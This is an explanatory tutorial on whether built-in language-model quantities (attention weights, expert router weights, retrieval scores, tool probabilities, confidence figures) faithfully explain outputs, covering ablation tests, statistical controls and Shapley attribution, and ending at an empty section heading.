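# Model quantities that look like explanations, and when to trust them

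## What these numbers are and where they enter the computation

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. It computes each piece through a long chain of arithmetic, and some of the numbers in that chain have names that sound like reasons. Attention weights suggest which parts of the text influenced the model. In models with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, router weights suggest which expert handled the question. A system that searches documents before it answers gives each passage a relevance score, and a system that can operate software tools gives each tool a probability. Almost any model will also produce a confidence figure on request. These are built-in quantities, meaning numbers the system produces as it runs rather than numbers an analyst computes afterwards to explain it. Most of them are easy to log, and people who have to account for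 an output often use them first.

How far to trust one of these numbers as an explanation depends first on what it does inside the system. Some multiply other quantities on the way to the output, while others never reach the language model.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

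After the last layer the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high softmax value therefore shows that a logit is well above the alternatives, but not how large it is in absolute terms. The same applies before the last layer, in attention and in many routers, which also use softmax.

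Developers can also divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. At temperature 2, the example gives roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, a flatter distribution in the same order. At temperature 0, by convention, the system picks the token with the highest logit.

### Attention weights

In the attention step the model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. For a position with query $q$, the weight on position $t$ and the resulting output are, in the notation of Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*:

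$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Position $t$ contributes $\alpha_t v_t$, its weight times its value vector, and the sum of these contributions goes on to the rest of the network. A large weight on a value vector with a small norm therefore adds little.

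Vaswani's team built a translator whose encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, had six layers with eight attention heads each. Each head independently calculates its own weights, so a 100-token sentence produces 48 tables of 100 by 100 weights, or 480,000 numbers. Anyone who displays "the attention" over a sentence has therefore picked a layer and a head, or averaged over several.

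Current large models depart from the textbook formula, sometimes in ways that change what a weight refers to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a model family that handles a million tokens of context. To save computation and memory, the models merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries, so outside a window of recent text, each attention weight applies to a block of tokens rather than a single token. In some layers, a separate component called the "lightning indexer" first scores the blocks, and only the highest-scoring ones enter the attention calculation. The index scores are not used after that. Each head also has a learned extra term in the denominator of its softmax. If the three logits above were attention logits and the extra term had a logit of 3, the weights would shrink to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. They would add up to 0.36,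 and the remaining 0.64 would not be assigned to any text.

### Router weights

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward step with several parallel networks, the experts, plus a small router that determines which of them run. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard form. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$, applies softmax, and keeps the set $\mathcal T$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts:

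$$g_i(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x)_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

The router weight $g_i(x)$ multiplies the output of expert $i$, and the router computes new weights for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer. OLMoE, one of the open models examined in *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026), has 16 of these layers with 64 experts each. It runs eight experts per layer for each token, so a single token passes through 128 expert computations, each with its own weight, and no single expert produces the answer.

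Many models rescale the selected weights so that they sum to 1. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) writes out this option. Two selected experts with scores of 0.30 and 0.20 end up with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and so do two with scores of 0.03 and 0.02. The rescaled weights therefore don't show how far the selected experts scored above the ones left out.

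Selection and weighting can use different numbers. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) uses the routing scheme of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, in which the training procedure adds a bias to each expert's score to even out the workload. The router picks experts by their biased scores but sets their weights from the original scores, so an expert can run even though a rejected one had a higher original score. The same layer has a shared expert that runs for every token and has no router weight, so the logged weights leave out part of what the layer did. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces learned selection in its first few layers with a fixed hash function of the token's identity number, so a given token goes to the same experts regardless of the sentence it appears in.

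### Retrieval scores

Retrieval-augmented generation puts a search engine in front of the language model. The search component turns the user's query and every stored passage into vectors and ranks the passages by how closely the vectors align, most often by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. The system pastes the top $k$ passages into the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a standard template for this, in which each passage appears with a document number, a source and a page. The score does not appear. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *BERAG*, write the usual arrangement as

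$$P(y \mid x, Z) \simeq P_\Theta(y \mid x \circ z_1 \circ \dots \circ z_K)$$

where $x$ is the query, $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the passages, often in ranked order, and $\circ$ means that one text follows another. There is no similarity term on the right-hand side. If the top passage had scored 0.71 instead of 0.91 and kept its place, the prompt would have been identical to the last character, and so would the distribution over answers. The score sets which passages get in and in what order. That is real influence, since a passage below the cut cannot contribute anything, but it stops at the door of the model.

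The original system worked differently. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, ran the generator separately on each retrieved passage and added up the results, weighted by the retriever's probability for that passage:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

In this design the retrieval probability $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is a multiplier in computing the output, so doubling one passage's share would shift the output. Chen and colleagues later used the idea for questions about images and added a step that updates each passage's weight after every token of the answer. Their starting weights come from a small network trained for the purpose, not from the search engine's scores. Interpreting a retrieval score therefore requires knowing which kind of system produced it. The common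 kind, which pastes passages into the prompt, uses the score only before it generates the first word of the answer.

### Tool-selection probabilities

An agent, in the current sense, is a language model connected to software it can operate. It calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments as text, and the probability of choosing a tool is the probability of writing its name:

$$P(\text{tool}) = \prod_j p(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<j})$$

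A tool name that spans three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68, the product of the three. In some models, the probability of calling any tool is separate from the probability of picking a particular tool once a call has started. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) points out that Qwen3, an open model family, begins every call with a special marker token, so the choice between calling a tool and answering directly depends on the probability of that token. A system with a large toolkit may also have a retrieval score. *ToolWeaver* (2026) describes systems in which a search component ranks the tools like documents, and the "tool score" in the log of such a system is this retrieval score.

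The system draws its next token from this probability distribution. At temperature 0, it calls a tool whether the tool's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. The probability comes at the end of the computation and combines the effects of everything before it, so a probability of 0.9 on a file-deletion tool shows that deletion was very likely, but not which sentence in the prompt made it likely.

### Confidence

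Token-probability confidence uses the same raw material. One version, which *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) includes among several, is the exponential of the average log probability of the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$c = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j\Big)$$

For the three tokens above this gives 0.88, where the plain product gave 0.68. Both figures are correct, but the average removes the penalty for length, so a dashboard that reports "confidence" without naming the formula leaves readers to guess between two figures twenty points apart. Formulas can also differ in which tokens they include. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) takes the product over a tool call but leaves out the formatting tokens, which occur in every call and made the estimate noisier. Multiple-choice questions are simpler because the answer is one token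 and its probability can be used directly.

The token probabilities helped produce the answer. Code outside the model calculates the confidence figure after the tokens are generated, so this figure played no part in producing the answer and has an effect only if a program acts on it. Subramani and colleagues derive a rule for using confidence to decide whether to execute tool calls. If a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a correct call does good, the agent should execute the call only when confidence is above 0.9.

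Stated confidence is text the model generates, so it has no formula. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, obtained it in a separate pass, showing each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and asking it to choose among ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The stated confidence could not have influenced the answer, because the answer had already been given. When a model states its confidence before answering, the statement is part of the context for the answer and may well affect it.

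A model starts computing its stated confidence before it reports it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced this computation in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, partly by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. Steering at the line break directly after the answer shifted the reported confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the report, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Blocking attention between positions indicated that the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, holds it at the line break and retrieves it for the report. The stored activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence are therefore different measurements, and one cannot replace the other.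 Most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only one of the two available.

Confidence figures can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 0.7 are correct. Discrimination is how well the number separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its scale. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer has a calibration error of zero but, as Subramani and colleagues remark, is mostly useless. Halving every figure a system reports can ruin its calibration but doesn't change its discrimination.

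| Quantity | What computes it | When | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Each attention head in each layer | For every token the model processes | Multiplies value vectors |
| Router weight | The router in each mixture-of-experts layer | For every token, before the outputs of the experts combine | Multiplies the output of a selected expert; the same score, or a biased version of it, usually selects the expert |
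| Retrieval score | A search component outside the language model | Before the model receives the prompt | Sets which passages enter the prompt and in what order; multiplies output probabilities only in designs like the original one |
| Tool-selection probability | The softmax after the last layer | As the model writes the call | Is the distribution from which the system draws the tool's name |
| Token-probability confidence | The same softmax, then code outside the model | After the answer | Nothing, unless a program compares it with a threshold |
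| Stated confidence | The model, as ordinary output text | Usually after the answer | Nothing, unless a person, a program or later text makes use of it |

### Plausible and faithful explanations

People are tempted to read these numbers as reasons in good part because of their names. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and Lopardo and colleagues observe that the weights seem to show what a model is paying attention to as it decides. Similarly, the word "expert" makes it natural to expect that one expert handles medical text and another mathematics, as Lasy and colleagues put it before testing the idea. A ranked list of passages looks like a bibliography, and Lewis and colleagues presented retrieval partly as a way to make a model's knowledge open to inspection. Programmers name tools to describe their purpose, and people use the word "confidence"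 about their own judgement. Softmax adds to the temptation because its outputs sum to 1, which makes them look like shares of responsibility.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model may be worse than none, because the judge will act on it.

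An explanation can also help people without reflecting how the model reached its answer. They imagine a display that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use the display make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlighted words had no effect on the model's answers. A reviewer who finds that a heat map "makes sense" has therefore measured only its plausibility.

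Built-in quantities such as attention weights and router weights have one apparent advantage over explanations generated afterwards, because they were part of the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against relying on this. In their view, a claim that something is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as an after-the-fact explanation. Having taken part is weak evidence when 480,000 weights took part, and the right test depends on whether someone wants to use the number to forecast an outcome, show an influence, rank several influences or reveal what a component is for. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. With the same model and formula, a reading may be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering.

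## Deciding what the number is supposed to show, and how to test it

Suppose a hospital's chatbot, built on a mixture-of-experts model, answers a question about a drug dose. In the log, expert 17 has the highest router weight in its layer, 0.4, just before the answer begins. A reviewer could interpret that weight in four ways.

Someone could use expert 17's weight to make four kinds of claim. A prediction claim is that answers are more often right when the weight is high. An influence claim is that the answer would have been different if expert 17 had been given another weight or removed. A ranking claim is that expert 17 made more difference to the answer than the experts with lower weights. A role claim describes what expert 17 is for, such as being the model's medical expert.

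A number can support one of these claims without supporting the others. A confidence figure that code computes after the answer may predict errors very well, but it cannot have influenced the answer. An expert that does something every sentence needs, such as handling punctuation, may strongly influence medical answers without being medical in any useful sense. The usual mistake is to collect evidence for the claim that is easiest to support and then state a harder one.

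| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Accurate forecasts on cases that played no part in choosing the formula or threshold | A good fit on the cases used to choose them |
| Influence | A change in the output after someone changes the number or the thing it labels | A correlation between the number and the output |
| Ranking | Larger output changes for high-ranked items than for low-ranked ones, over many cases | A large effect for the top item, with no test of the others |
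| Role | Effects that are larger on the named task than elsewhere, and larger than other components have on that task | A list of inputs on which the component was active |

### Association and intervention

Testing a prediction claim doesn't require a theory of how the model works. The tester collects cases with known outcomes, uses some to choose a formula and a threshold, and measures how well the number predicts the outcome on the rest. The held-out cases have to resemble those the system will be used on, since a relation that holds for English-speaking doctors may not hold for patients writing in Portuguese.

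The other claims are about what would happen if something changed, and records of ordinary behaviour can't settle that. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not answer a question on the rung above. Questions on the lowest rung are about association, or whether A and B go together. Questions on the middle rung are about intervention, or whether changing A changes B. Questions on the top rung are counterfactual and concern a single case, such as whether B would have been different this time if A had been different.

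Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to language models, with refusal as their example. Let $y$ stand for whether a model refuses a prompt and $h$ for its activations at some layer. The two lower rungs then correspond to two different findings:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$$

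The left-hand formula means that looking at the activations helps predict refusals, so refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't show that the layer has any part in refusing, because an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. In the right-hand formula, "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. If refusals become more or less common after the experimenter replaces $h$ with $\tilde h$, then intervening at this layer changes refusal on prompts like the ones in the test. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak.

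More broadly, the paper argues that findings about model internals so often hold on the test set and fail afterwards because many different mechanisms can fit the same observations but predict different results on new data. An analyst who has not ruled out the alternatives therefore has little reason to expect the favoured mechanism to hold elsewhere. Well-chosen interventions rule out some of these alternatives. Joshi and colleagues point to failures that fit this account: classifiers that read a concept from activations until the type of text changes, edits to a model's stored facts that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and steering directions that become unreliable on prompts unlike those used to find them.

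A competing, pragmatic view would judge a method by its results on well-chosen practical tasks, without asking whether it identifies causes. This seems right for claims about prediction. A number that reliably flags wrong answers is useful whether or not it reflects their cause, though, as with any predictor, it may fail under new conditions. But predictive success, however great, cannot establish that what the number measures influences the model's output.

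Researchers often word their findings too strongly. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with what its method could establish, and in 53.5% the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. That figure is uncertain because language models did the annotation and their agreement was moderate. It also drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatement. Because the study measured wording, the figure does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

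### Running the test

Engmann and colleagues designed a procedure for testing whether routing statistics identify the experts that matter. Most of it also applies to other built-in quantities.

The tester first decides whether to change the number or the thing it labels. In a system that pastes passages into a prompt, changing a passage's retrieval score may do nothing, while deleting the passage may change the whole answer. With a router weight, the tester can change the weight or remove the expert's output. If the layer rescales its weights to sum to 1, the tester also decides whether to rescale after removing an expert. Rescaling strengthens the remaining experts, so the test then changes two things.

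The next choice is what kind of change to make. Removal deletes a passage or sets a component's output to zero. Replacement uses a stand-in, such as the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on a randomly drawn input (resample ablation). Swapping takes the value from a matched input that differs only in the detail of interest, such as the same sentence with different names. Steering adds a direction to the activations and varies its strength.

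The choice of intervention affects what the result means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. An average over medical questions still carries the information that the question is medical, while an average over varied text mostly does not, so a test for a medical expert could give opposite results depending on which average is used. Swapping isolates a detail more precisely, but well-matched pairs are hard to construct outside simple tasks. Steering, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, lets the experimenter control the behaviour. However, the steering direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not use it in its ordinary computation.

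The tester then measures the output, since a change inside the model can fade before reaching it. Engmann and colleagues use the change in loss, where loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For whole answers, *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) deletes passages and adds up the log probabilities that the model still gives to the tokens of its original answer. Counting how many answers flip from right to wrong is easier to explain but misses smaller shifts. The scale also matters, because a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.02 are equal as differences in probability, but the second is about nineteen times as large on the log scale.

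#### Pairs, and how many

For a ranking claim, it is not enough to show that removing the top-ranked item does damage, because removing any item might. Engmann and colleagues therefore work in pairs. At each sampled token position $t$, they silence the highest-ranked active expert and record the change in loss, do the same for the lowest-ranked active expert, and subtract:

$$D_t = \Delta L_t^{\text{high}} - \Delta L_t^{\text{low}}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{standard deviation}(D)}$$

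Both measurements come from the same position, so the comparison does not mix easy tokens with hard ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect, Cohen's $d$, so we can compare layers and models whose losses change by different amounts. If the ranking is valid, $d$ should be reliably above zero.

Each of their tests uses 200 pairs. For small effects the standard error of $d$ is close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the 95% interval is roughly

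$$d \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{200}} \approx d \pm 0.14$$

If the differences follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.14 means that the higher-ranked item has the larger effect in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for a useless ranking. A measured effect of zero would be consistent with true rates from 44% to 56%. That result would be enough to reject a ranking that someone hopes to rely on case by case, but it wouldn't rule out a weak tendency. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs, or 800.

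Loss changes can be tiny at most positions and very large at a few, and those few can dominate the mean. As a check, Engmann and colleagues add a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences rather than their sizes. They treat a result as noise when the two tests disagree, which reduces false alarms but misses more real effects.

#### Baselines, controls and corrections

Any ablation takes something away from the model, so some damage is normal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, deal with this by also removing a random set of components of the same number and type. They study circuits, small sets of components that seem responsible for a task, and calculate

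$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model gets 80% right when intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then 0.5. Reporting only the fall from 80% to 30% would attribute all 50 points to the circuit, even though removing a random set of the same size lowers accuracy by 10 points.

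Another baseline replaces the whole network with a random one. In an experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and did much better than guessing at every layer. But classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did well enough that the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. In a similar test on parts of speech, much of the information was already present in the input tokens and survived a pass through random layers. High accuracy therefore supported the claim that the information could be predicted from the activations, but it was little evidence of what training had taught the model to compute. The check doesn't take much compute, since twenty random copies are enough to reach a p-value below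 0.05.

A positive control guards against the opposite error by showing that a test that found nothing could have found something. Engmann and colleagues reran their procedure with each token's own router weights instead of averages over a whole body of text, and it did detect an effect in one layer of one model. For passages, a tester can use facts that the model cannot know. Nematov and colleagues wrote documents about invented places, so that removing the only passage with the answer had to affect the model's response.

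The software also needs checking. Before collecting data, Engmann and colleagues confirmed that their loss matched that of a standard implementation, that it returned to its starting value after they removed an ablation, that it varied between positions, and that silencing an expert had a larger effect at a position where it was active than at one where it was inactive. A script that failed the last check could produce a convincing null result.

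Finally, the tester corrects for the number of tests. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so Engmann and colleagues, who ran twenty tests per model, required a p-value below 0.0025. The salmon in the title of the 2025 paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of tests, a standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. Someone who looks through 48 attention heads for one that tracks errors should expect two or three to pass at the 5% level by luck, so the correction has to count all 48, including those left out of the report.

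#### What a role claim adds

A component can be necessary for a task because it is necessary for every task. To call expert 17 medical, a tester would have to show that silencing it hurts performance on medical questions more than on questions about law or cooking. Silencing expert 17 should also hurt performance on medical questions more than silencing other experts does.

Li and Subramani ran this kind of comparison on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They built each circuit from 1,000 examples and tested the effect of removing it on 200 others. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The same components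 recurred across examples, and most of the circuits passed the necessity test, so an analyst who stopped there could have been persuaded that the components had a task-specific role they did not have. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but a typical one covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any given example.

The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. The circuits two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where identical circuits score 1, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A feature's label can also be misleading. Joshi and colleagues note that if honest texts in a data set also tend to be formal, the labels "honesty" and "formality" fit the same feature equally well, and only examples that separate the two can show which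 label fits better.

### Ablations that put the model in states it never meets

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input, and only this loss reflects the component's importance. Spoofing is the effect of the substitute value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or combine with the other activations into a state that never occurred in training.

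To separate them, they replace the output of a component $\mathcal A$ with one constant for all inputs, chosen to disturb the model's predictions as little as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal A}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $\mathcal M_{\mathcal A}(X,a)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference. A constant carries no information about the particular input. Zero is also a constant, so any extra damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing.

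They tried this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage from zero ablation came from the zeros themselves. Zero ablation also ranked the components differently. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from swapping in values from matched sentences, compared with 0.91 for the best constant. The choice of ablation can therefore overturn a claim about which components matter most, which is a more serious problem than exaggerating a component's influence.

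These figures come from one narrow task on a small model, and we don't know how large the problem is elsewhere. An easy precaution is to repeat the test with a second kind of ablation. Li and Subramani did this with means instead of zeros, and their conclusions held. Deleting a passage disturbs the model less, because a prompt with nine passages is as ordinary as one with ten.

### Redundancy, interaction and the division of credit

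Even a clean ablation can miss a cause. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text in its context states the date, and another, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to output the same date. Deleting either text changes almost nothing because the other is sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests of whether the output would have changed without a given cause systematically miss causes that are each sufficient alone. He adds that even if changing A changes B and changing B changes C, changing A may not change C, so a tester who has shown the first two effects also has to test whether A affects C.

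A different error arises when inputs interact. In another example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The answer that Alice is taller than Charlie requires both texts, so each would appear unimportant in a test that gives the model one text at a time.

#### A worked example

Take a system with two passages, A and B, and let $v$ be the probability of its answer. This probability is 0.2 with no passages and 0.9 with A, B or both.

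The leave-one-out score of a passage is the fall in $v$ when only that passage is removed. A scores $v(AB) - v(B) = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, and B also scores 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.7.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could arrive. If A arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and gets 0.7. If it arrives second, it adds nothing. The average is 0.35, and B gets 0.35 by the same reasoning. For $n$ passages the general formula is

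$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $D$ is the full set of passages and $S$ runs over the subsets without passage $j$. The values always add up to the total change, here 0.7.

Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when one passage is removed and everything else stays. Zero is the correct result here, since an editor can delete A alone without affecting the output. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the two zeros that neither passage mattered, or that it is safe to delete both. The Shapley value instead divides credit between the passages. A's share is 0.35, but adding or removing A never changes the probability by that amount. It changes it by 0.7 or not at all.

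Shapley values also miss something, which becomes clear if we change the example so that the answer needs both passages, as with Alice and Charlie.

| | Either passage is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Both passages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values are the same whether the two passages are duplicates or the answer needs both. But an operator who wants to get rid of a false answer has to remove both passages if they are duplicates, and only one if the answer needs both. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases. With only two candidates, it makes sense to report all four probabilities instead of a summary.

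#### What the figures cost

For $n$ passages, leave-one-out takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one with all the passages and one with each passage removed. Exact Shapley values take a run for each of the $2^n$ subsets. With ten passages, leave-one-out takes 11 runs and exact Shapley values take 1,024. With twenty, the counts are 21 and more than a million.

Sampling makes Shapley values affordable. The tester draws $M$ random orders, adds the passages one at a time and averages, which takes about $M \times n$ runs. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use 50 orders for problems with around ten sentences, with a small trained network standing in for the language model, and prove a limit on the error. For values between 0 and 1, ten items and 95% certainty, the sampling part of that limit is

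$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2 \times 10/0.05)}{50}} \approx 0.49$$

which is larger than the 0.35 in the example. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. In the two-passage example each order gives A either 0 or 0.7, so the standard error after 50 orders is about 0.05. Still, someone who wants a guarantee on ten passages will find it cheaper to run all 1,024 subsets.

The extra computation makes Shapley values somewhat more accurate. Nematov and colleagues took 100 questions with ten documents each and used exhaustive search to find the group of two to five documents whose joint removal hurt the original answer most. Across three small open models, the documents with the highest Shapley values made up 70% to 80% of that group, compared with 52% to 62% for those with the highest leave-one-out scores. An approximation that fits a linear model to 64 sampled subsets reached 71% to 79% with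 less computation.

Exact Shapley values still left out a fifth or more of the documents that mattered. In the invented documents, when two near-duplicates both contained the answer, whichever came first in the prompt received the higher score. The formula treats the passages as an unordered set, although their order in the prompt can affect the model's output. When a question needed two documents, one to identify a planet's most popular actor and one to give that actor's salary, the salary document received far more credit in either order, even though the question couldn't be answered without both. This is probably because the salary document contains the words of the answer, which makes the model more likely to produce them even without the document that identifies the actor.

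## Attention weights and the dispute that set the standard of proof

For years researchers presented attention weights as explanations, usually as a heat map over the input text. When Jain and Wallace (2019) examined this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, they knew of no formal test of whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output. Their paper started a dispute in which each side had to define "explanation" and say what would count as evidence against one.

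The early evidence comes mostly from small classifiers that predate large language models. In these systems a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each word has a single attention weight, so nobody has to choose which layer or head to examine.

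### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews, news stories and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

For the first test, they compared the weights with leave-one-out scores and with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leave-one-out. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two measures put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with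 half for unrelated rankings. Across all the data sets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is arbitrary, and this alone could lower the correlation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem. But gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, even though irrelevant words should have lowered their agreement too.

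In the second test, they kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For one scathing film review, the heat map highlighted "waste" and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some where one word had most of the weight.

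They then searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals but with almost the same prediction. In its simplest form the search is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x,\tilde\alpha),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat\alpha$ are the original weights and $\tilde\alpha$ the new ones. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is the change in probability when there are two classes, and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. The search often found weights near the maximum distance. In the scathing review, it produced a heat map that highlighted "was" instead of "waste". The clearest exception was the diagnosis of diabetes. When the notes did indicate diabetes, a few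 telling words seemed to carry the evidence, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

### How many items have to go before a decision flips

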